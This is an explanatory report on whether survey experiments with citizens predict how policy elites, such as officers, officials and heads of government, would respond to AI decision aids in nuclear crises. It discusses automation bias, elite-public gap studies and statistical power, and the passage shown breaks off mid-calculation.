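# Whether experiments on the public predict how policy elites use AI advice in a crisis

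## What would it mean for findings from the public to hold for policy elites?

Armed forces are bringing artificial intelligence into warning, planning and targeting, and social scientists have begun to test how people treat its advice in military and nuclear crises. Many of their experiments recruit ordinary citizens. In a real crisis, the decisions would fall to policy elites, meaning officers, officials and heads of government whose positions let them make, advise on or carry out security decisions. Whether the citizens' results also hold for elites is a question of external validity. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of experimental researchers, quotes a textbook's definition of the term as "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes". This section considers only variation in persons,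 which is a separate matter from how well imaginary stakes stand in for real ones.

### A warning and the people who receive it

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites, when the console signalled a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Other satellites in the same system matched the warning, and the console gave it the highest reliability rating. Petrov found no confirmation outside the satellite system. Poor weather prevented a visual check, and no radar data corroborated the launches. Five missiles also seemed far too few for a first strike. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the warning was real at 50/50. Sunlight on the satellites' infrared sensors had triggered it. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, reconstructed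 these events largely from Petrov's later interviews.

Petrov answered to supervisors at the warning system's headquarters. They reported to the general staff, who would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, about retaliation. The American chain is similar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), warning officers draw on two independent sources that rest on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. If they identify an attack, the defence secretary and senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describe it to the President over an emergency link and set out the options. Only the President can order a launch, and can do so without anyone's agreement. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the President would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

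A warning of attack may reach the President through a civilian adviser. On 9 November 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from ringing Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which quotes this account from Robert Gates's memoirs, traces the alarm to test software that had somehow got into the live display at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command.

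These people face different choices. A warning officer judges whether the alarm is genuine, a commander what to do with the forces meanwhile, an adviser what to tell the leader and how soon, and the head of government whether to strike. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list monitoring, planning and decision-making as separate official functions of the American system, but expect them to blur together in a crisis. The distinction still matters for choosing which elites to compare with the public in an experiment. Answers to "Would you launch?" should be compared with those of heads of government, who would make that decision, and answers to "Is this warning real?" with those of duty officers, as Petrov was.

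### Advice from a machine

An AI decision aid is software that gives a person an assessment or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Stated US policy limits AI in nuclear command to this role. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use, and General Anthony Cotton, while head of the command that runs the nuclear forces, said that AI would be used to speed up human decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide, but warns of false positives like the one in 1983.

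A person in Petrov's seat could then face a screen showing, for example, a 70% chance of an attack while radar and satellite readings look normal. Deference means moving one's own judgment toward the machine's recommendation, whether or not doing so is wise. Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong directions from the machine, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion means relying on a machine less than its accuracy warrants, for example by rejecting its right answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They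 say the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Calibrated reliance means following a machine as much as its accuracy and one's own justify. A single choice can't show whether someone's reliance is calibrated, because a person who follows a wrong warning may have had good grounds to trust a system with a long record of success, and a person who rejects a wrong warning may simply distrust all machines. People also need a record of the machine's performance to calibrate their reliance on it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that leaders will not have enough data on how a warning aid performs in a crisis, and that quiet years could lead them to trust a system that has never had a real attack to detect.

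Two kinds of knowledge might help. One is domain expertise, meaning knowledge of and practice in the task itself, such as reading warning data. The other is AI knowledge, meaning understanding of and experience with AI systems. Petrov had domain expertise, since he had an idea of what a first strike ought to look like. He had also spent several weeks debugging the main computer and knew that the satellites were patchy, which is about as close to AI knowledge as an officer could come in 1983. An officer today may well have one kind of knowledge without the other.

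### Why researchers ask citizens, and what random assignment does

Heads of government rarely take surveys about nuclear war, and serving warning officers are few, busy and sworn to secrecy. Elites also cost more to recruit, since survey firms sell access to thousands of ordinary respondents, whereas each elite respondent may require a personal introduction. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries for an aircraft-identification task. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who are far easier to reach than generals. They recruited through one compulsory course, whose director emailed 529 cadets and offered a tiny amount of extra credit, and 236 cadets finished the task.

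A survey experiment isolates a cause by random assignment. Every respondent reads about the same crisis, and some, chosen at random, also see the AI aid's assessment. With enough respondents, the two groups will be alike on average in age, temperament, politics and all other traits, even those nobody measured. Suppose 30% of the group with the aid choose to launch, against 10% of the group without it. If this difference of 20 percentage points, called the treatment effect, is larger than chance would readily produce, the aid caused it. The same logic underlies early-warning scenarios such as the one Tao gave to 113 volunteers in *AI-nuclear integration*.

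The comparison group determines which effect the experiment isolates. People who see a recommendation may change their minds because it is advice, regardless of who gives it. Kahn and colleagues therefore told some respondents that a recommendation came from an AI algorithm and others that it came from a human analyst, and kept the rest of the wording identical. In a conjoint experiment, by contrast, respondents rate profiles, of AI systems for instance, and the researcher randomly varies several features of those profiles at once.

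Random assignment makes the groups within a sample alike, but it doesn't make the sample resemble people outside it. To compare populations, researchers run a paired experiment, which repeats the same or nearly the same experiment on an elite sample and a public sample drawn from the general population or an online panel. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be elites, so a paired experiment can show that officers and citizens react differently to an AI aid, but not whether training, age, sex or something else explains the difference.

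### Levels, effects and direction

Someone who says that findings from the public "hold" for elites may mean one of three things. A claim about levels is that the same share of elites as of the public would launch under the same conditions. If that is false, there is a gap in levels. A claim about effects is that AI advice changes the choices of elites by as much as it changes the choices of the public. A claim about direction is only that the advice pushes both groups the same way.

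The gap in effects has a simple formula, in which each term is the share of a group that makes some choice, such as launching:

gap in effects = (elite with AI − elite without AI) − (public with AI − public without AI)

The gap in effects is a difference between two differences. Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* describes estimates of the same form in the political scientist Joshua Kertzer's comparison of elites with ordinary citizens. Rearranging the terms shows that the gap in effects also equals the gap in levels with the aid minus the gap in levels without it. Elites' levels can therefore be far below the public's, but if the distance is the same with and without the aid, the gap in effects is zero.

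Two invented examples show how the claims come apart. The percentages are shares of respondents who launch.

| Invented example | Public, without AI → with AI | Elites, without AI → with AI | Gap in effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels differ, effects do not | 10% → 30% | 2% → 22% | (22 − 2) − (30 − 10) = 0 points |
| Effects differ, starting levels do not | 10% → 30% | 10% → 14% | (14 − 10) − (30 − 10) = −16 points |

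In the case where elites go from 2% to 22%, their launch rate is 8 points below the public's in both conditions, but the aid adds 20 points in each group. A researcher with only public data would overestimate how often elites launch but estimate the aid's effect correctly. In the case where elites go from 10% to 14%, a pilot study without the aid would have found the same launch rate in both groups, but it would not have shown how differently they respond to the aid.

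The direction of the effect holds in both examples, since the aid raises the launch rate in every group. It would not hold if the elites' launch rate had fallen from 10% to 6% with the aid, perhaps because they became wary when the machine contradicted their own reading of the data. In *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, Slough and Tyson (2025) call this kind of agreement between studies sign-congruence. It is a weaker condition than equal effects, because two effects can have the same sign but differ greatly in size.

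The conclusion that the effects do not differ depends on measuring them in percentage points. When the aid raises the elites' launch rate from 2% to 22%, it multiplies that rate by eleven, while it only triples the public's. Comparing ratios is also valid, and by that measure the elites reacted far more strongly. A group that starts at 2% also has almost no room to fall, so an aid that recommends restraint will appear to have little effect on such elites, however persuasive they find it.

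Small elite samples also make the effects hard to estimate. Suppose that each condition had 100 elites, who went from 10% to 14%, and 1,000 citizens. The usual 95% margin of error on the gap of −16 points is then about 10 points either way, so the gap would be statistically significant. But the elites' own effect of 4 points has a margin of about 9, so researchers could not tell whether the aid had raised the elites' percentage, lowered it or left it unchanged. For the same reason, a paired experiment that finds no significant gap in effects has not shown that the gap is zero.

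Differences between samples do not by themselves create a gap in effects. Elites may be older than the public and more often male, but if age and sex do not affect how people react to machine advice, the public's treatment effect will still hold for them. The effects differ when the groups differ in a trait that changes the reaction. To use invented numbers again, suppose the aid moves people without AI knowledge by 22 points and people with it by 2. If one in ten citizens and nine in ten elites have such knowledge, the effect is 20 points for the public and 4 for elites, as in the lower row of the table. A researcher who had measured AI knowledge could then predict the elites' effect from public data by giving the knowledgeable citizens nine-tenths of the weight. This method fails if nobody measured the relevant trait, or if hardly any citizens in the sample have it, as with experience of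 working in a missile-warning centre, which very few members of an online panel have.

How much this matters depends on how the result is used. A forecast of how often leaders would launch on a false AI warning depends on levels, and the public's 30% would overstate the elites' rate by 8 percentage points in one invented example and by 16 in the other. A forecaster who already knew the elites' launch rate without the aid could add the public's treatment effect to it, but this works only if the effect carries over. In the example where it does, adding 20 points to the elites' 2% gives the correct 22%. In the other, adding 20 points to their 10% gives 30%, but the true rate is 14%.

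A defence ministry can rank two interface designs without knowing how often officers would launch wrongly with each. Suppose that, among citizens, a display with a bare recommendation raises the rate of wrong launches by 20 percentage points, and a display that also shows the raw sensor data raises it by 5. The ranking holds among officers as long as the bare display still does more harm, even if both effects are smaller. To decide whether the better display is worth its price, however, the ministry needs to know the size of the effect among the people who would use it.

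Showing that a bias exists requires the least evidence. One sample of citizens who follow a machine's wrong advice when data they can read contradicts it is enough to prove that people do this. For the finding to extend to elites, only the direction of the effect has to match, meaning that wrong advice raises their error rate too. An increase of 4 percentage points would be enough, though a study with 100 elites in each condition could easily miss it.

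## Do elites and the public usually respond alike in foreign policy experiments?

Political scientists have long argued over whether experiments on students and citizens can explain how leaders behave. From the 1950s onwards, psychologists and economists showed that people depart from perfect rationality in systematic ways, and scholars of international relations used these findings to explain how governments threaten, bargain and go to war. Most of the experimental subjects were university students. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor objected in *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* (2013) that experienced leaders reason differently from students, and that anyone who studies elite decisions should experiment on elites where possible.

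### Why leaders might react differently

Their main reason is experience. Hafner-Burton and colleagues listed 18 psychological traits that could affect political decisions, and found some evidence that experienced people differ from beginners on six of them. Experienced people are less loss-averse, meaning they are less inclined to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. They also use rules of thumb better when information is complex. But they are more prone to overconfidence, so experience does not make people more rational in every respect. For most traits that psychologists have studied, nobody had compared experienced and inexperienced people.

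Experimenters measure strategic skill by how many rounds of other players' reasoning a person takes into account before choosing. One study compared undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology with economics doctoral students, the institute's trustees, and 20 chief executives and other company heads. Subjects with training in game theory came about one round closer to the theoretical solution. Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that American business and political decision makers scored higher than non-elite samples, mostly because nearly all of them made some attempt at strategic reasoning. The evidence is mixed, though. A 2018 chapter by Helland, Monkerud and Løyning is titled "Seasoned Parliamentarians Perform Worse Than Students in a Lobbying Experiment".

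Selection is another reason to expect a difference. People reach high office through particular schools, connections and records of performance, so they may have differed from the public before they took office. A newly appointed minister would already have the traits that help people get appointed, but not those that come from years in the job.

Leaders are also accountable to voters, a legislature or a superior officer. Some theorists of democracy have argued that government service teaches restraint, because politicians learn that opponents can later use an unfair tactic against them. Politicians face much less of this pressure when they answer an anonymous questionnaire. Accountability could therefore make leaders in office behave differently from the public even if a paired experiment finds no gap between the two groups.

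All of these arguments depend on what kind of experience elites have. Hafner-Burton and colleagues describe studies in which world-class players of the board game Go easily beat novices at it but only slightly outperformed them at a related game played on the same board with somewhat different rules. Similarly, a general with thirty years of service may be an expert in logistics but have little experience reading satellite warnings.

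### Officers and students choose a counterterrorism technology

Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) directly tested the objection in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*. They recruited 46 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and 50 officers from a leadership course at the US National Defense University, according to the study's report, *Decision Making Under Conditions of Uncertainty* (Vedlitz, Mintz and colleagues, 2005). Each subject chose among border-crossing sensors, environmental monitors, local emergency responders and doing nothing. A computer screen showed a grid of these four options against three criteria (military, economic and political). Subjects opened the cells they wanted to read, and the software recorded which ones, in what order and for how long. The experimenters randomly varied whether the text stressed the chance that the project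 would get funding or the chance that it would not, and whether the technology was certain to work as designed.

More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, while more than 90% of the officers recommended doing something. The officers also tended more to satisfice (take the first option that clears some threshold) and less to maximise (compare all the options and take the best). Mintz adds in *The Pentagon Computerized Process Tracing Experiment* that officers fixated on one option and often ignored critical information.

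Mintz and colleagues concluded that relying on students to play national security officials may bias results. They have good evidence that students and officers differ in how often they choose to act, since the gap was more than 23 percentage points, which chance would rarely produce even in samples this small. But only about 25 officers read each version of the text, so the experiment could show little about the effects of changing it, such as whether officers respond differently when the technology becomes less certain. The students were also undergraduates, who are younger than most citizens as well as less experienced than officers.

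### Kertzer's comparison of 162 treatments

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared elites and the public using a large collection of paired experiments instead of single studies. In some of them, a convenience sample, such as students, stood in for the public. The elites were current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and people in similar positions. Guntermann and Lenz, who later re-examined the data, count 26 studies. Kertzer obtained 162 pairs of treatment effects from them because many tested several treatments or measured several outcomes.

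Only some of these studies concern foreign policy. The others include a test of whether newspaper opinion pieces change readers' minds and the lobbying experiment on members of parliament. Kertzer's overall result therefore describes political behaviour in general.

For each pair, Kertzer subtracted one treatment effect from the other and tested whether the gap differed significantly from zero. It did in 39 of 162 pairs, or 24%. At the usual 5% threshold, 162 tests would produce about eight significant gaps by chance even if elites and the public always reacted identically. Kertzer therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that depends on its rank. With a 5% limit, the nineteenth smallest of 162 has to be below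 19/162 × 0.05, or about 0.006. After this correction, 19 gaps remained significant, or 11.7%, and Kertzer concluded that elite and public effects do not differ significantly about 88% of the time.

The 11.7% is the share of treatments for which the data were strong enough to show a gap, not an estimate of how often gaps exist. The correction guards against false positives but also causes some real gaps to be missed, particularly where the elite sample was small.

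Kertzer's second analysis compared attitudes, using twelve rounds of parallel American surveys from 1975 to 2018. The surveys covered 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public, and included 1,504 matched questions. He calculated how closely the two groups' answers correlated across questions, before and after adjusting for demographic characteristics. The correlation ranged from 0.38 (in 2016) to 0.80 (in 1986) before adjustment, and from 0.76 (in 1998) to 0.90 (in 1986) after it. Much of the apparent disagreement between leaders and the public thus came from demographic differences between the two groups.

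For example, suppose 70% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates support a trade agreement, whether or not they hold office. If 95% of elites and 35% of the public are graduates, 69% of elites and 57% of the public will support the agreement. This 12-point gap comes entirely from the difference in education, not from holding office.

Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), a blog post on an early version of the paper, took this to mean that elites argue from class and demographic biases rather than expertise, and that expertise is therefore less valuable. That goes well beyond the evidence, because Kertzer compared opinions on policy, which do not measure skill at a task. Two people may agree about sanctions even if only one can tell a missile's heat from reflected sunlight. Adjusting for education may also remove part of what expertise contributes, since many experts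 acquired their expertise by studying. The composition result concerns attitudes, so it does not show that demographic make-up accounts for the 19 significant gaps in effects.

### How many of the treatments moved anyone?

Guntermann and Lenz dropped 23 of the 162 treatments from the comparison, most of them placebos, including 12 from the study of opinion pieces that measured views on issues the pieces had not discussed. This left the corrected share of significant gaps at 12%. They then pooled similar treatments within the same study, which turned the remaining 139 effects into 90 more precise estimates. The number of significant gaps rose from 16 to 21, or 23% of the estimates, even though there were fewer tests, which suggests that imprecision had hidden some gaps.

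Guntermann and Lenz still judged that Kertzer's result survived these checks. Their larger doubt was whether the treatments had worked. Only 28 treatments had a statistically significant effect on the public, and only 30 on the elites. They compared these counts with a total of 139 treatments, but the counts were made after pooling, so 90 is the fairer base. Even then, about two-thirds of the treatments had no detectable effect in each group. If elites and the public both skim past the paragraph containing a treatment, its effect on each will be near zero, and the two effects will match however different the groups are.

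The share of significant gaps, corrected for multiple tests, depends heavily on whether the treatment had an effect:

| Treatments compared by Guntermann and Lenz | Significant gaps in effects |
|---|---|
| All, after exclusions and pooling | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| Significant effect on the public | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Significant effect on the elites | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Researchers checked that respondents had registered the treatment | 6 of 13 (46%) |
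| Elite sample larger than 50 | 18 of 69 (26%) |

Where neither group showed a significant effect, only 7% of the gaps were significant. Where both did, 63% were.

The 63% figures probably overstate how often elites differ from the public. In a small sample, only large estimated effects reach significance, so selecting the significant elite effects tends to select overestimates. An overestimated elite effect will look different from the public's even when the true effects are equal. Selecting treatments that affected the public causes less distortion, because public samples are usually larger. The 43% figure is therefore more useful, though it rests on only 28 treatments, several from the same studies.

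Guntermann and Lenz's percentages include differences in both the size and the direction of effects. Their most striking example, from work by Steven Rosenzweig, is a difference in direction. Citizens thought voters would reject candidates who support political violence, while elites, if anything, thought this support might help such candidates.

Other checks were more favorable to Kertzer's conclusion. When Guntermann and Lenz looked only at experiments conducted with elites in person, where a staff member could not have answered in the politician's place, the share of significant gaps was 19%. They also recalculated everything without one extremely precise estimate from *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017), which tested whether precise probability assessments bias the decisions of national security professionals. Removing it left the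 overall share of significant gaps almost unchanged, at 24%.

Guntermann and Lenz also compared the answers of elites and members of the public who had received no treatment. Across the studies, the two groups' average answers correlated at 0.87, or 0.86 after the exclusions, without demographic adjustment. This is a strong association, and the studies cover topics well beyond foreign policy. But a constant difference between the groups does not lower the correlation. If elites chose force 15 points less often than citizens in every scenario, the correlation would be 1, but a forecast of elite choices based on the public's answers would be 15 points too high each time. Guntermann and Lenz cite the experiment by Mintz and colleagues as a case in which the two groups made very different decisions.

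### Why a non-significant gap does not prove equality

Most of Kertzer's 162 comparisons produced no significant gap, and it is tempting to read each of them as a finding that elites and citizens react alike. How much any one of them shows depends on its margin of error. Suppose researchers run a paired experiment on 120 elites and 800 citizens. Half of each sample sees an AI decision aid's warning and half does not, which makes groups of 60, 60, 400 and 400, and about 50% of respondents choose to raise the alert level. A share near 50% has a variance of about 0.25 divided by the size of the group. The gap in effects combines all four shares, so the variances add up:

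standard error = √(0.25/60 + 0.25/60 + 0.25/400 + 0.25/400) ≈ 0.098

The standard error of the estimated gap is about 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 19 points on either side of the estimate. If the aid raised the share by 20 points among citizens and by 12 among elites, the estimated gap would be −8 points, with an interval from −27 to +11. That gap would not be statistically significant, but taking the citizens' 20 points as given, the data would be compatible with effects on elites ranging from a 7-point decrease to a 31-point increase.

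With samples of these sizes, a true gap of 10 points would be statistically significant less than one time in five. The chance of detecting a real effect is called statistical power, and Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that it averages 11% in political science studies.

Surveying more citizens would barely reduce the margin of error. When each sample is split evenly and outcomes are near 50%, the standard error simplifies to √(1/elites + 1/citizens), so most of the error comes from the smaller elite sample. With 120 elites, the margin would still be about 18 points even with an unlimited number of citizens. With 50 elites and 800 citizens it is about 29 points, so the fact that gaps were about as common in studies with more than 50 elites does little to rule out low power. For the 50 officers and 46 students who chose a counterterrorism technology, the same formula gives a margin of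 40 points for the gap between the two groups in the effect of either treatment. The true margin would be somewhat smaller for the choice between acting and doing nothing, because the officers were nearly unanimous.

Larger elite samples would help, but elites are hard to recruit. Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021), written by researchers who had run such studies, reports that elites were more likely to take part if they were assured of anonymity and university ethics board approval, and understood what they would gain. The researchers also met gender discrimination in some dealings with elites. Such obstacles affect which elites end up in the sample as well as how many.

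Equivalence testing is the usual way to avoid misreading a non-significant result. In an ordinary test, the researcher assumes that the gap is zero and checks whether the data contradict that. In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes that the gap is large enough to matter and needs evidence against that. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a margin, for example 10 percentage points, below which a gap would make no practical difference. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap of −10 points or lower and the other to rule out a gap of +10 or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher may call the effects equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10.

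The study with 120 elites could not have ruled out a gap of more than 10 points between elites and citizens. Its 90% interval extends 16 points either way, so it would include such gaps even if the estimated gap were exactly zero. To have an 80% chance of ruling them out when the true gap is zero, a study would need a standard error of about 3.4 points. With 5,000 citizens, that takes just over 1,000 elites.

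A wider margin makes the test easier to pass but weakens the conclusion. With a margin of 20 points, the study would pass if the estimated gap were smaller than about 4 points. That margin would be far too wide for a forecast of how often officers would launch on a false alarm.

Pooling many paired experiments also increases precision, and this is the main strength of Kertzer's approach. A large collection can show that big gaps between elites and the public are not typical, even when few of the experiments could rule out a big gap on their own. But pooling helps only when the treatments are similar enough to share an effect, and averaging over dissimilar treatments can hide the few to which elites react differently.

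### Politicians and citizens given the same temptation

*Elitism versus Populism* (Bram 2025) has since provided evidence that elites and the public respond similarly, using a treatment that clearly had an effect. Its experiments tested whether politicians respect the rights of the minority party more than citizens do in American domestic politics. Respondents rated their support, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support), for proposals that would weaken the minority party in a hypothetical legislature or local government, such as replacing a bipartisan committee that draws voting districts with one appointed by the governor. In the control condition they did not know which party would benefit, and in the treatment condition it was their own.

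Party advantage raised average support for the proposals among state legislators from 0.34 to 0.46, or about 12 percentage points of the scale. Among the public it raised support from 0.44 to 0.56, which Bram reports as an effect of 11 points. Legislators were about 10 points less supportive than the public in both conditions, but the effects differed by about 1 point. Among local officials the effect was about 17 points.

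The treatment moved all three groups in the same direction, so doubts about failed treatments do not apply here. The samples were also large for this kind of work, with 308 state legislators, 432 local officials in the analysis and 829 citizens who supported a party. But only 5.4% of the legislators Bram emailed answered, and 62 of the 308 came from New Hampshire, which has an unusually large legislature. The comparison is also not quite exact, because legislators and local officials each read two proposals suited to their office, while the public read all four.

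Bram also found, like earlier researchers, that politicians were more committed than citizens to minority rights when the questions were abstract. In the concrete cases, both groups let party advantage override that commitment. Elites also differ among themselves. Local officials' support barely changed when their own party would benefit in the counties with the least electoral competition, but it rose by about 19 points in the most competitive counties. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.124), but it fits the idea that a politician's situation matters as well as the job itself.

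### From the average treatment to advice from a machine

No machine gave advice in Bram's experiments or in any that Guntermann and Lenz describe. The collected results can still supply a starting guess about whether elites and the public would respond alike to AI advice, but the guess depends on which treatments are used for comparison. Across all of Kertzer's pairs, about one in eight showed a significant gap between the effects on elites and on the public. Among treatments that changed the public's responses, the share was about two in five, and this is the relevant comparison for an AI recommendation that has already changed citizens' choices.

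AI advice might also not follow the average, because its effect may depend on expertise. Bram's treatment appealed to party loyalty, which politicians and partisan citizens both have. People can weigh a machine's warning of an attack against the radar and satellite data, and a trained warning officer can learn far more from those data than a citizen can. The officer may therefore need the machine less, or may recognise a pattern in its output that makes the warning more convincing. Experiments using opinion pieces and redistricting proposals do not test which of these happens.

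## Are nuclear choices an exception?

Kertzer's collection of paired experiments covered political behaviour in general, so it leaves open whether nuclear weapons are a special case. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, cite the collection as a sign that findings from the public usually carry over to policymakers, but add that several studies have found relatively large gaps between elites and the public in their level of support for nuclear strikes. The evidence on whether experimental treatments affect the two groups differently is thinner and more mixed.

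### Support for nuclear strikes among citizens and elites

Some scholars credit the absence of nuclear war since 1945 partly to a "nuclear taboo", a norm so strong that using the weapons becomes almost unthinkable. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) looked for this taboo in the American public and found only a weak aversion. Respondents became much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were better than conventional ones at destroying a critical target. Those who objected mostly feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Because the respondents were citizens, the results could not show whether a president or a general would be as easily persuaded.

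Researchers still draw lessons about leaders from studies of citizens alone. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave 2,957 American adults a mock news article about a costly ground war with Iran that the United States was likely to win. Respondents chose between fighting on and a nuclear strike that would end the war. The researchers varied the number of American troops who would die if the fighting continued, from 100 to 40,000, and whether the bomb would kill 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. Support for the strike grew with the expected American losses. Some respondents also came to accept the bomb that would kill 100,000 once they saw it beside the one that would kill 2 million. Slovic and colleagues urged caution about assuming that decision-makers will avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis. That warning is sound if leaders react in the same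 direction as citizens, even if far fewer of them would choose the bomb.

Surveys suggest that politicians are less willing than the public to support using nuclear weapons. For *German views on US nuclear weapons in Europe*, Onderco and Smetana (2021) had YouGov put identical questions to 101 of the 709 members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and to 2,020 German citizens. Respondents imagined a war between NATO and Russia in the Baltics and rated four possible uses of the American nuclear bombs stationed in Germany. Two were demonstration explosions over an unpopulated area, one to halt a Russian invasion and the other to answer a similar Russian explosion. The others were a strike on Russian military units and a strike on Kaliningrad after Russia had used a nuclear weapon against NATO troops. Averaged across the four uses, 7% of the parliamentarians and 14% of the citizens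 agreed with nuclear use, while 77% and 58% disagreed. The rest, a larger share of the citizens, did not know. Among people who gave an opinion, about 8% of parliamentarians and 19% of citizens were in favour.

In some respects, the parliamentarians were less opposed to nuclear weapons than citizens were. A majority of them (57%) believed that the bombs in Germany deter nuclear attacks on NATO, against 34% of citizens, and fewer of them wanted the bombs withdrawn unconditionally (32% against 41%). Onderco and Smetana suggest that politicians hear more of the diplomatic argument that nuclear use is unacceptable and know more about its consequences. A later summary, *What Europeans Think About U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Onderco and Smetana, 2022), called the difference between elites and the public substantial but "neither linear nor simple". *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons*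 (Smetana and Onderco, 2022) also reported gaps between German citizens and parliamentarians on nuclear use, deterrence, withdrawal and the feasibility of global disarmament.

The German figures also provide weak evidence about how the two groups respond to circumstances. The most popular of the four uses, a demonstration in response to a Russian one, was acceptable to 13% of parliamentarians and 18% of citizens. The overall averages imply that acceptance of the other three averaged about 5% among parliamentarians and 13% among citizens. Support for the demonstration was therefore about 8 points above that average among parliamentarians and 5 points above it among citizens. This does not show that elites react more strongly, because 8 points represents only eight parliamentarians and the scenarios differed in several ways at once. But there is no sign in these figures that parliamentarians'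 greater reluctance made them insensitive to the situation.

In *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) ran parallel experiments on the US public and on US military officers and strategists. He sampled the public once before the war in Ukraine and once after it began, and the officers and strategists after it began. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to support nuclear use than the public. Logan argues that most citizens know little about nuclear weapons and rarely think about them. In line with this, citizens who knew or cared more about the subject were, like the elites, less likely to support nuclear use.

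If knowledge explains the gap, researchers could estimate elite support by reweighting a public sample toward its well-informed members. But citizens' knowledge is not randomly assigned. Well-informed citizens may have read about nuclear weapons because the weapons already horrified them, whereas officers learn about them as part of the job. The two groups could then give similar answers for different reasons and respond differently to new information.

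Politicians do not differ from citizens on every question about weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Experimental research finds no elite-public gap in how human rights are weighed* describes four survey experiments on arms exports among citizens and parliamentarians in Britain and Germany. Human rights violations and benefits to the exporting country both changed support for a sale, but the researchers found no evidence that politicians weighed them differently from citizens. These experiments measured effects, while the German nuclear survey measured levels. Both results could therefore hold for the same subject, so they do not show that nuclear weapons are an exception.

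### Citizens as a constraint on leaders

Even if citizens are poor stand-ins for leaders, their opinions may affect what leaders do. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments by Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo on members of the Israeli parliament. The members were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports a similar experiment on nuclear weapons, published as *Atomic Responsiveness*. UK parliamentarians and government employees in the United States and Britain read three scenarios in which the researchers varied how strongly the public supported a nuclear strike. In the first, Iran had carried out a chemical attack, and the participants' own country might respond with the first nuclear strike of the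 conflict. In the second, North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon. The third was a conflict between India and Pakistan, which participants judged as outsiders.

In the Iran scenario, participants who read that the public favoured a strike were significantly more likely to endorse one themselves and to believe that their country would launch one. In the North Korean scenario, public support significantly affected UK government employees but not US employees or UK parliamentarians. In the South Asian scenario, all groups found India's nuclear threats more credible when the Indian public strongly supported them.

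The Iran result is good evidence that public opinion matters to people in government, but Peace Research Center Prague reports only whether the effects were significant, not their size. The split in the North Korean scenario is harder to interpret because similar true effects may produce a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another, as the power calculations for small elite samples show. A nuclear attack may also have settled the matter for many participants, giving them less reason to consult public opinion.

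These findings give a second reason to study how citizens react to AI advice. If voters would forgive a leader who ordered a strike on an AI's recommendation, the leader would run less political risk by following it. Researchers can measure this constraint without assuming that leaders think like voters, but they need a sample that represents the electorate and must measure the level of approval as well as the treatment effect.

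The constraint probably matters more in a crisis that lasts weeks than in one that lasts minutes. A president with less than ten minutes to respond to a warning cannot commission a poll and would have to rely on an existing, possibly wrong, impression of what the public would accept.

### How a low starting level can hide an equal reaction

Elites start from lower support for nuclear use, which makes it hard to tell whether they respond less to a treatment. Suppose an AI decision aid's warning raises the share of citizens who would launch from 20% to 35%, and the share of elites from 3% to about 6%. In percentage points, the effect is 15 among citizens and about 3 among elites. It is about 12 points smaller among elites, who seem barely to respond by this measure.

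The picture changes if the researcher compares odds. The odds of launching are the share who launch divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio is the odds with the aid divided by the odds without it:

citizens: 20/80 = 0.25 without the aid, 35/65 ≈ 0.54 with it, so the odds ratio is about 2.15

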